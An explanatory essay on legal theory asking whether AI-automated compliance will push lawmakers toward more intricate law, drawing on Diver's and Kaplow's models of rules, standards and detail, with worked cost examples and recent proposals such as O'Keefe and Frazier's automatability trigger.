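# Will cheap AI compliance make law more intricate?

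## Rules, standards and the cost of following the law

People and firms subject to regulation spend money finding out what the law requires, doing it and proving that they did it. A good part of that money pays for office work such as reading legal texts, keeping records, filling in forms and writing reports. AI systems can do a growing share of this work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) uses the term "automated compliance" for the prospect that AI will perform such tasks cheaply and with little human labour. The first effect would be to save money for whoever has to comply. But if complicated law becomes cheap to follow, lawmakers may write more of it, or write law in a different form. Judging whether that is likely requires a few older ideas about how laws are built and who pays for them.

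### Rules and standards

Legal theorists commonly sort legal commands into rules and standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. The content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, is settled afterwards, case by case. A driver can tell whether she is under the speed limit by reading a road sign and a speedometer, but to follow the standard she has to guess what a police officer, and perhaps later a judge, will think reasonable for that road on that night.

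*Rules, Standards, and Such* (Clermont 2020) points out that any law that guides a decision has the form "if these conditions hold, then this consequence follows". In a pure rule, the "if" is a fact that anyone can check, such as whether a car was going faster than 55 mph. In a standard, it requires a judgement of degree or value, such as whether the car was going unreasonably fast. A rule is predictable and easy to apply once it exists, but it prohibits some harmless conduct, such as driving at 60 on an empty, straight road at noon, and permits some dangerous conduct, such as driving at 50 in fog. People who know exactly what a rule allows can also arrange their affairs to stay just within it. A standard is easier to write and fits individual cases better, but it leaves people unsure in advance whether their conduct is legal.

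Most law mixes rules and standards. California's Basic Speed Law, as described on the LA County Department of Public Works' *Speed Limits* page, is a standard that forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, the visibility, the traffic and the surface and width of the road. California also has numerical limits, which are rules. The limit is 65 miles an hour on most highways, and 55 on two-lane undivided roads or when towing a trailer. Someone driving at 60 in thick fog on a 65 mph highway can be under the numerical limit and still break the law.

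Numerical speed limits are partly based on the standard of driving at a reasonable and prudent speed. According to the City of Chico, in northern California, one widely accepted way to set a limit is to measure how fast people already drive on the road, assuming that about 85 percent of them choose such a speed. Engineers use these measurements to estimate what the standard would require of a typical driver, and the city posts that estimate as the limit.

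Laws outside traffic regulation also mix rules and standards. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern lawsuits in American federal courts, use a standard when they require judges to disallow requests for evidence that are "unreasonably cumulative". They use a rule when they let anyone who is at least 18 and not a party to a lawsuit deliver the papers that open it. The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to general-purpose AI models with "high impact capabilities", a phrase whose meaning lawyers could dispute for years. It then presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

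Tax law consists mostly of rules, while antitrust law, which governs monopolies and cartels, relies heavily on standards. Clermont doubts that anyone can say where standards stop and rules begin, because theorists disagree about both the dividing line and what exactly they are measuring. Clermont prefers to ask whether a law works as a yes/no checklist or requires someone to place the facts on a scale. For most purposes it is enough to treat "rule" and "standard" as the two ends of a range. A shift from standards to rules is then a move along that range, and it can be partial.

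### Volume, form and intricacy

People who complain that law is getting too complicated may have any of three changes in mind, and the three can happen separately.

The intricacy of a law is the number of conditions, exceptions, cross-references and calculations that a person needs in order to know what it requires. This is different from the volume of law, and from whether a law is a rule or a standard. Suppose a town's only traffic law is a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. If the council passes one-sentence laws on parking, noise and stray dogs, the volume of law grows but the speed law stays the same. If the council instead replaces "reasonable speed" with "30 miles an hour", the amount of law stays the same but the speed law changes from a standard to a rule, which most drivers would find easier to follow. The council might then amend the limit to 30, except within 200 yards of a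 school, where it is 20 on weekdays in term time, unless the vehicle is a bus as another section defines buses, in which case the driver must work out the limit from the vehicle's weight. This amendment makes the law more intricate, though it is still a rule.

Standards can be intricate, as rules can. People easily confuse form with intricacy because they tend to picture complicated law as a long, fussy rule. American labour law protects employees who want to organise but excludes independent contractors, so the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, has to tell the two apart. It uses a list of ten factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, a 1958 summary of judge-made law, and reproduces the list in *The Atlanta Opera, Inc* (2023). The factors include how much control the hirer has over the details of the work, how much skill the work takes, who supplies the tools and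 the workplace, how long the job lasts, whether pay goes by the hour or by the job, and what the two sides believed they were agreeing to. The list is not exhaustive, and the Supreme Court requires the Board to weigh everything together "with no one factor being decisive".

In the Atlanta case the Board weighed the ten factors for an opera company's make-up artists, wig artists and hairstylists, and decided that they were employees. It also overruled its 2019 decision, which had put a worker's opportunity for entrepreneurial profit at the centre of the test. The factors stayed the same, but the Board changed how it combined them, and a hairstylist could not have learned that from the list.

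The rule on who may deliver court papers is simple by comparison, with two conditions that can be checked against a birth certificate and the first page of the lawsuit. Other rules are much harder to apply. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would at first have covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered certain modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. These provisions are all rule-like, but a developer near the thresholds would still have needed accounting and engineering expertise to apply them, and would have had to check which thresholds were in force at the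 time.

A legislature can make law more intricate without changing its form, or simplify it while changing its form. A count of pages or statutes measures the volume of law and gives only indirect evidence about its intricacy or form.

### Three places where law costs money

The drafting cost of a law is the cost of working out what it will contain, including the research, consultation, negotiation and voting that come before it takes effect. A duty to drive reasonably needs little of this work, while setting a numerical speed limit for each road requires a traffic survey of each one. Bodies that do such work continuously have running costs. O'Keefe and Frazier mention an early version of a California bill on companion chatbots for children that would have created a Kids Standards Board, at an estimated $7.5 million to $15 million a year.

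Compliance cost is what it costs a person or firm to obey the law, and it is usually the cost that critics of a regulation talk about. O'Keefe and Frazier collect some estimates. The average American firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. California put the initial cost of complying with its 2018 consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. Governments bear compliance costs too. Federal agencies must prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment, and a 2014 report by Congress's audit office found that the average statement took 1,675 days to finish and cost between $250,000 and $2 million.

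The last cost is adjudication cost, which is what enforcers, courts and the parties spend applying the law to a case after the fact. It includes inspections and complaint handling as well as trials. In the opera case, this meant a hearing record, a round of briefs from the two sides and dozens more from unions, trade associations, state governments and members of Congress.

Changing a law to lower one party's costs often raises another's. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the handbook that EU officials use to estimate the effects of proposed laws, gives two examples. Letting firms choose how to meet a requirement may lower their costs, but it makes checking on them harder and requires more professional judgement. Scrapping a reporting duty spares firms the reports but may force the authorities to send more inspectors, as could happen with food hygiene or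 with banks' large exposures to single clients. The choice between rules and standards involves a similar trade-off, which the legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed in the 1990s.

### Paperwork and substance

Compliance has two kinds of cost, which AI affects very differently. Paperwork costs come from finding and interpreting rules and from documenting and reporting compliance, while substantive costs come from changing a product or practice.

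The European Commission illustrates the distinction with an air quality regulation that requires a factory to keep a register of its emissions and stay below a pollution threshold. Keeping the register doesn't change how the factory runs, but staying below the threshold may require buying and installing new filters. The Georgetown law professor Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, makes a similar distinction using a ban on facial recognition. Police departments would have to dismantle the systems they own and find other ways to investigate crimes. That may be expensive, but Ohm does not count it as "compliance burden", which Ohm reserves for the effort of understanding a law, organising a response and documenting it.

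The Commission and Ohm draw the border differently. The Commission classes the hours a firm spends learning its new obligations and planning how to meet them as "adjustment costs", like the filters, and counts only labelling, reporting, monitoring and similar duties as administrative. Ohm's category is wider and includes sophisticated work that needs interpretation and judgement. It is more useful for thinking about AI, because language models can read and interpret legal text. Some costs are hard to classify under either scheme. Quality-assurance requirements add an estimated 23 percent to the cost of concrete and 41 percent to the cost of steel in American nuclear plants, and quality assurance includes both testing the material and keeping records about it.

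The Commission estimates administrative cost with a simple formula:

cost per year = hourly labour cost × hours per task × number of firms × times per year

Suppose 2,000 factories must each update an emissions register every month, each update takes five hours, and an hour of staff time costs €40. The register then costs industry 2,000 × 12 × 5 × €40, or €4.8 million a year. (Officials would then subtract the cost of any record-keeping the factories would have done anyway.) If software that costs next to nothing to run cuts the five hours to thirty minutes, the annual cost falls to €480,000. Spending on filters would not change. Every extra condition or cross-reference in the rules takes time to read and apply, but with the hours per item cut to a tenth, a regulator could require a register ten times as detailed and leave the factories paying the original €4.8 million.

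AI could most directly lower the cost of paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier expect it to help firms keep up with changes in the law, turn legal requirements into internal procedures, file reports, train staff and correspond with regulators. It would do much less for physical work such as guarding a building. It also could not shorten a delay that the law imposes, such as a six-month wait before a company releases a model, or replace people where the law requires them, as when a board of directors must review a decision or a company must consult the public. Ohm adds that compliance with ambiguous regulations will be hard to automate and that AI systems cost money to run. Drafting could also cost less, because an agency with AI could write and compare many more versions of a proposed rule and sort through the public's comments on each. Adjudication costs could fall too, because a regulator's AI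 system might tell a firm within moments whether a plan is lawful, which would prevent some disputes.

Whether any of this changes the law depends on what lawmakers do with the savings. They may write rules where they would once have written standards, or cheap case-by-case judgement by machines may push them towards standards instead. Ohm warns that they may also write laws, in either form, with more conditions, exceptions and calculations than people could have managed unaided. A change in form does not imply a change in intricacy, or the reverse. Tax law could stay as rule-bound as it is now and become several times more intricate, and the labour board's ten factors could become fifteen and remain a standard. Or a legislature could replace the ten factors with a checklist of two hundred yes/no questions, too long for any hairstylist to read but answerable by a machine in a second.

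## The economics of how detailed a law should be

By the 1970s, legal scholars were weighing the costs of drafting, complying with and adjudicating a law against the better conduct its wording could produce. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, argued that the choice between precise and general wording is largely a matter of minimizing costs. Precise wording costs more to enact but less to apply. Colin Diver developed this idea into a method for judging regulations in 1983, and Louis Kaplow modeled it in the 1990s. They worked out how the best wording depends on each cost, so readers can rework their arguments with some of those costs lowered, although none of them was writing about AI.

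### Three ways to ground a pilot

In 1959 the American aviation regulator barred people from piloting commercial flights after their sixtieth birthday. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, used this rule to examine what drafters give up when they choose one wording over another. Suppose the regulator wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver compared three ways of writing that into law:

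- Nobody may fly after turning 60.
- Nobody may fly who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident".
- Nobody may fly whose combination of age, experience, flying hours, weight, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements appears in a set of tables.

Diver calls a law transparent if its words have a meaning that everyone concerned accepts, accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without too much trouble, and congruent if it produces the results its drafters wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds some fit pilots of 61 and lets some unfit pilots of 55 keep flying. The ban on unreasonable risk seems to match the policy exactly, but two examiners could read it very differently. The tables could be transparent and congruent, but people would struggle to use them.

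Fixing one of these texts tends to introduce the faults of another. An exemption from the age limit for "reasonably healthy" pilots is vague. An exemption for anyone who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear, but it would exempt the wrong pilots. An exemption that was both clear and accurate would in effect reproduce the tables. Adding a list of factors to the risk standard helps little if nobody knows how much weight each factor carries. The hairstylists had the same difficulty with the labour board's ten factors.

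A rule's wording can also mislead readers about how clear it is or how easy it is to apply. If everyone in aviation took "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60", the risk standard would be as transparent as the age limit. The standard may also be no easier to apply than the tables, since a conscientious examiner might have to look into everything the tables list. Diver sketched an experiment to measure these qualities. Researchers would put hypothetical cases to a sample of the people the law addresses and record how often those people agreed with one another (transparency), how often they agreed with the drafters (congruence), and how much time or money they spent on their answers (accessibility). Diver thought such measures would be expensive and only rough.

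Automated compliance most directly affects accessibility. Software with a pilot's medical and flying records could check the tables in a moment, making them about as easy to use as the age limit. A doctor would still have to take the pilot's blood pressure, and the regulator would still have to find out which combinations of measurements predict accidents.

Diver proposed choosing among possible texts of a law by adding up their social costs and benefits in four categories, adapted loosely from Ehrlich and Posner: how well people comply, how often the law covers harmless conduct or misses harmful conduct, what the law costs to make, and what it costs to apply. The category that matters most varies with the subject. Diver expected plain rules where offences are easy to conceal, as with overfishing, and "highly flexible or intricate regulatory formulas" where the same discharge does far more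 damage in one stream than in another. Agencies with heavy caseloads tend towards plain rules. Of four federal agencies that Diver had studied, the mine safety regulator had the largest caseload and the most transparent standard for setting penalties.

Plain rules can cost more to administer than they first appear to. For example, pilots forced to retire at 60 will petition for exceptions, and hearing their petitions uses many of the same resources as applying a case-by-case standard.

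Making a law takes both research and agreement among legislators. Diver expected large legislatures whose members have divergent values to prefer open-ended wording, because they can agree more easily on a word like "unreasonable" than on a number. AI could do much of the research, but it is less clear that it could get legislators to agree on a specific number, such as a maximum blood pressure.

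### When a rule repays its drafting cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) defines rules and standards purely by when a law gets its content. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), an encyclopedia entry, restates the argument and illustrates it with hazardous waste. A rule might list the substances that firms may not release into the water supply, while a standard would ban releases of "hazardous" substances and leave courts to decide later which ones those are. The government has to commission studies to write the list. A standard lets it avoid them for now, but every firm then has to judge for itself whether its waste is hazardous, and every court has to hear evidence on the same question.

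Under this definition, the wording of a law matters less than what people can know in advance. If everyone expects courts to rely on a particular government study, a ban on "hazardous" releases works almost like a rule.

The government pays for its list of permitted disposal methods once, but the savings come each time someone uses it. Kaplow therefore recommends rules for common activities and standards for rare ones. A list is useful for the fluids that dry cleaners and garages dispose of, because they all handle much the same ones and few small businesses could work out the effects for themselves, whereas a list for a chemical that hardly anyone uses might never help anybody. The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how common an activity is, because a clear rule can affect the behavior of many people who never go to court. Conversely, negligence law produces many disputes, but some are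 about accidents too unusual for a rule to have been useful.

The cost side of this comparison fits in one line. A rule is cheaper than a standard when

extra drafting cost < n(cₛ − cᵣ) + m(eₛ − eᵣ)

Here n is the number of acts on which people seek legal advice, and m is the number of cases that courts or agencies decide. The cost of advice on one act, which is part of paperwork cost, is cₛ under a standard and cᵣ under a rule. Deciding one case costs eₛ under a standard and eᵣ under a rule.

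In an invented example, a rule on solvent disposal costs $800,000 more to draft than a standard. Firms seek advice on 2,000 acts, at $500 each under the standard and $100 each under the rule. Fifty cases go to a decision, at $20,000 each under the standard and $5,000 each under the rule. The rule saves 2,000 × $400, or $800,000, on advice, and 50 × $15,000, or $750,000, on cases. The total saving of $1,550,000 is well above the extra drafting cost, so the rule is cheaper overall.

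If AI cuts the cost of advice and adjudication by 90 percent under both the rule and the standard, the rule's saving shrinks to $155,000 while its extra drafting cost stays at $800,000, so the standard is cheaper overall. If AI also cuts drafting costs by 90 percent, the rule becomes cheaper again.

| | Extra drafting cost of the rule | Saving on advice and cases | Cheaper form |
|---|---|---|---|
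| Before AI | $800,000 | $1,550,000 | Rule |
| Advice and cases cost 90% less | $800,000 | $155,000 | Standard |
| Drafting costs 90% less as well | $80,000 | $155,000 | Rule |

Cheap legal advice by itself, if anything, weakens the case for rules, because a rule justifies its drafting cost by sparing people the expense of working out the law each time. The choice between a rule and a standard depends on how far drafting costs fall relative to the costs of advice and adjudication. With these figures, if advice and adjudication become 90 percent cheaper, drafting has to become about 81 percent cheaper for the rule to remain the better option. Research costs might fall that far, but if the cost of reaching agreement does not, standards become more attractive.

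The example holds the number of acts constant, which is doubtful, since people will ask for more advice when it costs less. If firms checked 20,000 acts instead of 2,000 at the new prices, the rule would again save $800,000 on advice, plus $75,000 on cases, and would cost slightly less overall than the standard even if drafting costs did not fall. The example also assumes that AI cuts the cost of advice by the same proportion for rules and standards. A system that predicted judges' decisions well might make advice about a standard nearly as cheap as advice about a rule, which would almost eliminate the rule's saving on advice. The legal scholars John McGinnis and Steven Wasick base their case for standards on improvements of that kind.

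The inequality counts only money spent on legal work. Kaplow argues that rules also tend to produce better conduct. People who can learn the law cheaply are less likely to give up a harmless activity out of caution, or to pursue a harmful one because they wrongly believe it is allowed. Rules can have this advantage even when courts would apply a standard with more subtlety, because subtlety that people don't foresee doesn't affect what they do. Good machine prediction would reduce this advantage too.

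Lawmakers who choose a standard may only postpone the work of writing a rule. When a court decides a case and its reasoning binds later courts, part of the standard becomes a rule, and someone has to work out its content then. Until that happens, people lack the guidance the rule would give. Waiting may bring more information, but Kaplow doubts that this usually justifies the delay. One lawsuit supplies a single data point, while a commissioned study could supply many. Lawmakers can also write a rule now and revise it later, as they often do with tax codes.

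### How many distinctions to draw

Rules can draw finer distinctions than standards, though people often assume the opposite because a judge applying a standard is free to consider everything. Judges seldom do so in practice. Kaplow points out that in an ordinary accident case with modest sums at stake, the parties will not commission many expert studies and the court will not spend months on the file. A tax code, by contrast, draws far more distinctions than a jury would if asked how much a taxpayer ought to pay. Lawmakers who have chosen between a rule and a standard therefore still have to decide how finely it should distinguish between kinds of conduct.

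*A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow 1995) analyses how detailed a law should be. Kaplow's "complexity" is close to intricacy, since a more complex law distinguishes more kinds of conduct. An environmental law might set a separate penalty for each pollutant instead of one penalty based on the average harm. This would discourage the worst discharges more and the mildest ones less, and both changes would be improvements. But a more detailed law costs more to draft, learn and apply. In the model, people also decide whether to learn the law. If the details are too expensive to learn, people ignore them, so the details don't change their behaviour.

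In another invented example, a factory solvent comes in two types that look the same. Half of all batches are mild and do $2,000 of harm each if a firm discharges them, and the other half are toxic and do $18,000 each. A simple law charges $10,000, the average harm, for any discharge. A detailed law charges $2,000 for a mild batch and $18,000 for a toxic one, but a firm has to spend $3,000 testing the batch and reading the schedules to find out which charge applies.

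For example, discharging a batch might be worth $6,000 to one firm, $11,000 to a second and $15,000 to a third. Under the simple law, which charges $10,000 for the discharge, the first firm does not discharge. The other two do, and after paying the charge they are $1,000 and $5,000 better off.

Under the detailed law, a firm that learns nothing still faces an average charge of $10,000, so if it stays ignorant it will do what it did before. The question for each firm is whether knowing the type of its batch is worth $3,000:

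- The $6,000 firm would discharge only mild batches, gaining $4,000 half the time, or $2,000 on average. That does not cover the cost of learning, so it abstains without finding out, even though half its batches would have been worth discharging.
- The $11,000 firm would gain $9,000 on each mild batch, or $4,500 on average. After paying to learn it keeps $1,500, which beats the $1,000 it would make by acting blind, so it learns the law and follows it.
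- The $15,000 firm would keep $3,500 if it learned, but it can expect $5,000 by going ahead regardless. It discharges without learning the law, and half the time it regrets doing so.

In Kaplow's model generally, people with little to gain from an activity give it up, people with a lot to gain go ahead without learning the details, and only those in between learn them. In the example, the extra detail improves the result by $500 for one firm in three.

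If the cost of learning falls from $3,000 to $300, all three firms learn.

| Value of discharging | Simple law | Detailed law, learning costs $3,000 | Detailed law, learning costs $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | Abstains: $0 | Abstains without learning: $0 | Learns: $1,700 |
| $11,000 | Discharges: $1,000 | Learns: $1,500 | Learns: $4,200 |
| $15,000 | Discharges: $5,000 | Discharges without learning: $5,000 | Learns: $6,200 |
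| Total | $6,000 | $6,500 | $12,100 |

Because each charge equals the expected harm, the firms' gains are also society's gains. With a thousand firms of each kind, the detailed law adds $500,000 when learning is expensive and $6.1 million when it is cheap. If the detailed law costs the government $2 million more to draft and enforce, the simple law is better when learning is expensive and the detailed law is better when learning is cheap, even though the solvents are the same.

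But the detailed law becomes the better choice only if AI reduces most of the cost of learning. Suppose that $2,000 of the original $3,000 went on laboratory work and $1,000 on reading the schedules. If AI cut only the reading cost by 90 percent, learning would still cost $2,100. The $6,000 firm would still abstain, and the $15,000 firm would still act without learning. The detailed law would add $1.4 million in total, less than it cost the government, so the simple law would remain the better choice.

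Even free learning can also justify only so much detail. If the two types of solvent did $9,000 and $11,000 of harm, none of the three firms would gain by knowing which type it had. Distinguishing between kinds of conduct is worthwhile only where they differ enough that knowing the difference would change somebody's decision.

Kaplow concludes that neither high compliance spending nor widespread ignorance of a law shows that it has too much detail. In the model, a thousand firms each spend $3,000 to learn the law, for a total of $3 million. If learning it cost $4,000, none of them would do so and the spending would drop to zero, but the details would then be useless. Widespread ignorance can also be harmless. Most drivers will ignore complicated rules about which routes hazardous cargo may take, but that does little damage if the few who regularly carry such cargo learn them.

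Firms can decide when learning the details of a law is worthwhile, but a court has to sort every case, including those of people who never looked at the details. If AI makes it cheap for firms to tell mild batches from toxic ones while inspectors still find it expensive, extra detail may be a mistake. Extra detail will also fail if courts assign cases to categories more or less at random, since firms have no reason to learn distinctions that nobody will enforce. Detailed law can also make disputes harder to settle by making the outcome depend on facts that only one side knows.

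In the solvent example, firms spend the right amount on learning because they pay for exactly the harm they do. Kaplow notes that people may have reason to learn too much or too little where courts make errors or liability depends on negligence. Self-reporting, which is common in tax and environmental law, also creates waste when firms pay for information that doesn't change what they do. A firm that values discharging at $20,000 will discharge either type of solvent. But if it owes $18,000 unless it can report that the batch was mild, a $3,000 investigation saves it $8,000 on average, so it will pay for the investigation even though the river receives the same discharge.

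### One fall in costs, two effects

Falling legal costs affect a law's form and its intricacy differently because the two choices depend on different things. The choice of form depends on how legal costs compare with one another, so if AI cuts all of them by the same proportion, the cheaper form stays the same.

Deciding how detailed to make a law means weighing legal costs against the value of better conduct. That value does not fall when legal work gets cheaper, since a toxic batch does $18,000 of harm whatever a lawyer charges. Before costs fall, the detailed solvent law costs the government $2 million and brings gains of $500,000, a net loss of $1.5 million. If the firms' learning costs and the government's extra costs both fall by 90 percent, the same law costs the government $200,000 and brings gains of $6.1 million. Lawmakers would then have good reason to add a distinction that was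 previously not worth its cost.

When drafting costs stay high and the other costs fall, a standard can become cheaper than a rule even as finer distinctions become more worthwhile. A lawmaker might then keep the ban on "hazardous" releases and expect courts to distinguish much more finely than they do now between compounds, concentrations, rivers and seasons. The law would become more intricate without adding any rules to the statute book. This works only if firms can predict how courts will draw the distinctions, so in practice the choice between a rule and a standard is not wholly independent of the choice of how finely the law should distinguish cases. Still, the theory gives stronger support to the prediction that cheap compliance will make law more intricate than to the prediction that it will lead lawmakers to choose rules over standards.

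### What the models leave out

These models are meant for a lawmaker who wants the best result for society. Diver and Kaplow both recognised that many lawmakers want other things. Kaplow mentions legislation designed to attract campaign contributions, and regulators who care more about their own costs than about everyone else's. Such a regulator would barely respond to a fall in firms' compliance costs but would respond quickly to a tool that sped up its own drafting. A law may also need detail to pass. The review essay *Complexity and Simplicity in Law* argues that complexity often comes from compromises between competing interests and values. An exemption that wins a needed vote may go into the law regardless of what it costs people to understand it.

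The solvent example also assumes that firms use their knowledge of the law to behave better, but some will use what they learn about a precise law to get around it. Kaplow accepts that vagueness may therefore be useful against tax evasion. More detail may also work if it blocks enough schemes that people stop inventing them, and a more complicated law could then even lower total legal spending. Cheap advice would help both careful taxpayers and evaders, so the models' prediction is least reliable where evasion is common.

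Vague standards do not always stop people from gaming the law, either. The legal scholars Feldman and Smith challenge the usual economic assumption that ambiguity hurts opportunists more than well-meaning people because opportunists find it harder to plan around. A later paper, also called *Rules versus Standards*, extends Kaplow's framework to cases where regulators do not know what compliance costs a firm. A regulator using a standard will try to learn this cost from the firm's behaviour, so a firm that is large relative to its market has a reason to comply less fully now, in the hope of softer regulation later. A rule fixed in advance removes that incentive.

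Tax law fits the 1995 model poorly for a different reason. The detailed solvent law was beneficial because it prevented harmful discharges. *Accuracy, Complexity, and the Income Tax* (Kaplow 1994) explains that the income tax needs some complexity to measure people's ability to pay, so complexity is beneficial partly because it shares the tax burden more accurately. The American standard deduction, a fixed sum that taxpayers can subtract from their income instead of listing individual deductions, gives up some of that accuracy to save work. If software did the listing for free, this argument for the deduction would weaken, but a legislature would still have to judge how much the extra accuracy was worth.

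Finally, the models treat learning the law purely as an expense, justified only by the conduct it produces. A pilot who learns from software that he may no longer fly, on the basis of tables he has never read, counts as fully informed. Diver also valued accessible law because people who can apply a law to their own situation can take part in decisions about themselves, which respects their dignity. But Diver then set such moral values aside as a guide to drafting, because they conflict with one another, and used social utility as a common measure. Software could make the tables quick and cheap to apply and still leave the pilot with no idea how to dispute the answer.

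## The case that cheap compliance will bring more intricate rules

In Kaplow's model, a lawmaker who wants the best result for society responds to cheaper legal work by drawing finer distinctions, but only where they would change what somebody does. Some recent writers expect, or fear, that lawmakers will add detail whether or not it does any good. They think the expense of compliance has held lawmakers back, and that AI could remove this restraint.

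The argument has four steps: AI makes compliance cheaper, firms therefore object less to new requirements, lawmakers notice, and they add detail to the law instead of letting firms keep the savings. Different authors argue for different steps, and the first has much better support than the last.

### Compliance at almost no cost

In September 2025 Ohm argued that AI will bring compliance costs so close to zero that "we should consider most regulations to impose no compliance burden whatsoever". Most compliance work is a simpler kind of legal work. Several American law schools teach it in degrees that usually take one year, compared with three for a full law degree. Ohm therefore reasons that if AI can do part of a lawyer's job, it can do more of a compliance officer's.

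Ohm then goes through the EU's AI Act, which critics have called cripplingly burdensome. The act is as long as a typical novel, and Ohm thinks teams of lawyers would need weeks to work out how its requirements fit together. Companies with "high-risk" systems must record dozens of kinds of information, from a system's intended purpose to its architecture, and write technical documentation for regulators and instructions for users. Ohm concludes that AI could do all or part of the work for each requirement, though cybersecurity would still need human experts.

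A German court case gives a more concrete example. German copyright law lets people copy images from the web for text and data mining, but owners can opt out in a "machine readable" way unless the copying is for scientific research. Much of the expert commentary took this to mean robots.txt, a file that lists in a standard format which automated visitors a website welcomes. Copyright owners sued LAION, a nonprofit that had compiled links to billions of images, which developers used to train image generators. The owners argued that they had opted out in ordinary prose in their terms of service. A trial court in Hamburg agreed that prose could be machine readable, because language models can now find a site's terms, read them and work out whether they forbid copying.

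Ohm presents the case as an example of automated compliance, but the ruling also made compliance more demanding. A company that might once have checked a single standard file would now have to interpret the terms of every site it visits, which human readers could not do at that scale. One trial court's reading of two words is weak evidence of a trend. Still, on that reading a legal duty grew because software could carry it out, and legislators could do the same on purpose. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) describes future systems that would deal with violations as soon as they occur, often before they do any harm. Once firms have such systems, a law could set deadlines of a few seconds, which no human department could meet.

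Ohm argues that cheap compliance takes away one of the main arguments against regulation. When critics ask whether a proposal imposes an undue compliance burden, the answer "will always be 'no.'" Ohm welcomes this, and expects many proposals to fail anyway because they address an unimportant problem, fit it badly or favour particular companies. But Ohm also warns that careless lawmakers might start to write laws that are "more complex and technocratic and beyond human comprehension", since AI could help firms comply with almost anything. Such laws could leave room for fraud and unfair competition, though Ohm does not say how likely lawmakers are to write them. Ohm wants lawmakers to keep writing rules that people can understand and explain, even when firms no longer need them to.

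### Regulation that waits for the software

In January 2026, O'Keefe and Frazier made what they call a "fairly modest" claim, that AI will reduce compliance costs in some cases. They expect more of the cost to remain than Ohm does. They also worry about timing, because a law that takes effect today imposes today's costs, even if compliance may become cheap later. Costs sometimes fall faster than regulators predict, as they did under the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan when renewable energy got cheaper, but a legislature that counts on this is taking a risk.

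Their solution is the automatability trigger, a clause under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can perform the required compliance work at a set cost and accuracy. They illustrate it with an imaginary bill that would fine anyone who exports the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of certain AI models without permission. The bill covers a model if its training used more than $10 million of computing and if it would help someone without advanced training in synthetic biology make a dangerous pathogen. To meet the second condition, the model must either raise that person's chance of success by 50 percent or halve their costs, compared with having only the internet.

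Testing a model for this ability relies heavily on human experts, which a large company could afford and a small one might not. The bill would therefore stay dormant until one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system exists which

- can tell whether the act covers a given model;
- wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of the models that the act does not cover, and misses no more than 1 percent of those it does;
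- is available to every affected firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation; and
- produces a summary that a human reviewer can easily interpret.

The numbers are placeholders for a legislature to change. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in SB 1047, is meant to confine compliance costs to firms that can afford them. The trigger instead caps what any firm has to pay, and it ties the start of regulation directly to AI progress. When evaluation software becomes good and cheap enough, the Secretary makes the determination and the law takes effect without another vote in Congress.

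In the podcast conversation *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?*, Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discuss the trigger as a bargain between people who want AI regulation soon and people who fear acting too early. Both sides agree to regulate later. O'Keefe points out that legislatures usually end up doing nothing, so an enacted law with a trigger is more useful to the first group than a promise to revisit the subject. The danger is that AI might become able to help make pathogens before it can run the tests. Frazier suggests that, as a backstop, the law could apply after, say, 18 months or three years even if no suitable software had appeared.

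O'Keefe and Frazier do not predict that any of this will make law more intricate. They hope that better tools will let regulators ask for the few pieces of information they need instead of broad disclosures. But some of their proposals could encourage more detailed rules. They suggest that advocates favour policies that are easy to automate, which would tend to mean requirements a machine can check. They also expect that firms using approved compliance tools could adjust to an amendment by sending different information through the same tool, without rebuilding their procedures. If firms can adjust that easily, lawmakers lose a reason to leave a law alone. The trigger also adds a condition, since a firm has to know whether the Secretary has made the determination.

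### Why lawmakers might use the savings

Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, goes further and describes a feedback loop. The essay is mainly about lawyers' jobs, and argues that AI will create more legal work than it removes, in part by lowering compliance costs. Chang argues that these costs have limited regulation, because policymakers had to weigh their goals against the burden of compliance. If the costs fall, new regulations may multiply. Someone then has to analyse each one, design a compliance programme, monitor it and handle the disputes, so the new rules bring back work that AI had taken away.

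Charlotin (2026) argues in *The Lump of Law Fallacy* that lawmakers want to regulate as much as they can and that, common sense aside, they refrain from micromanaging everything mostly because they feel people must be able to comply. Charlotin admits that legislatures do sometimes pass laws nobody can comply with. Charlotin adds that rules become more detailed, and not just more numerous, because people find ways around them and lawmakers write further rules to close the gaps.

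This mechanism is plausible, but it has less support than Chang's footnotes suggest. Chang cites O'Keefe and Frazier for the idea that cheaper compliance may lead to more regulation, but they don't predict this. Chang also quotes Ohm's warning, which applies only if lawmakers are not careful. Neither work measures how lawmakers have responded when compliance costs fell.

How much objections would weaken is also uncertain. Small firms have a real complaint about paperwork. Frazier puts the cost of having an outside law firm update a privacy policy at around $5,000, for a startup that might spend $55,000 a month in total. If software did the update for a few dollars, that complaint would disappear. But Rozenshtein objects that such sums are trivial for the biggest technology companies, and that they may oppose a regulation because of what it would stop them from doing. O'Keefe accepts this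 and thinks arguing about the substance would be healthier. But for the four-step argument, this means that some of the most powerful opponents of a regulation may have as much reason to fight it as before. Objections should weaken most where the burden is mainly paperwork, as with reporting duties.

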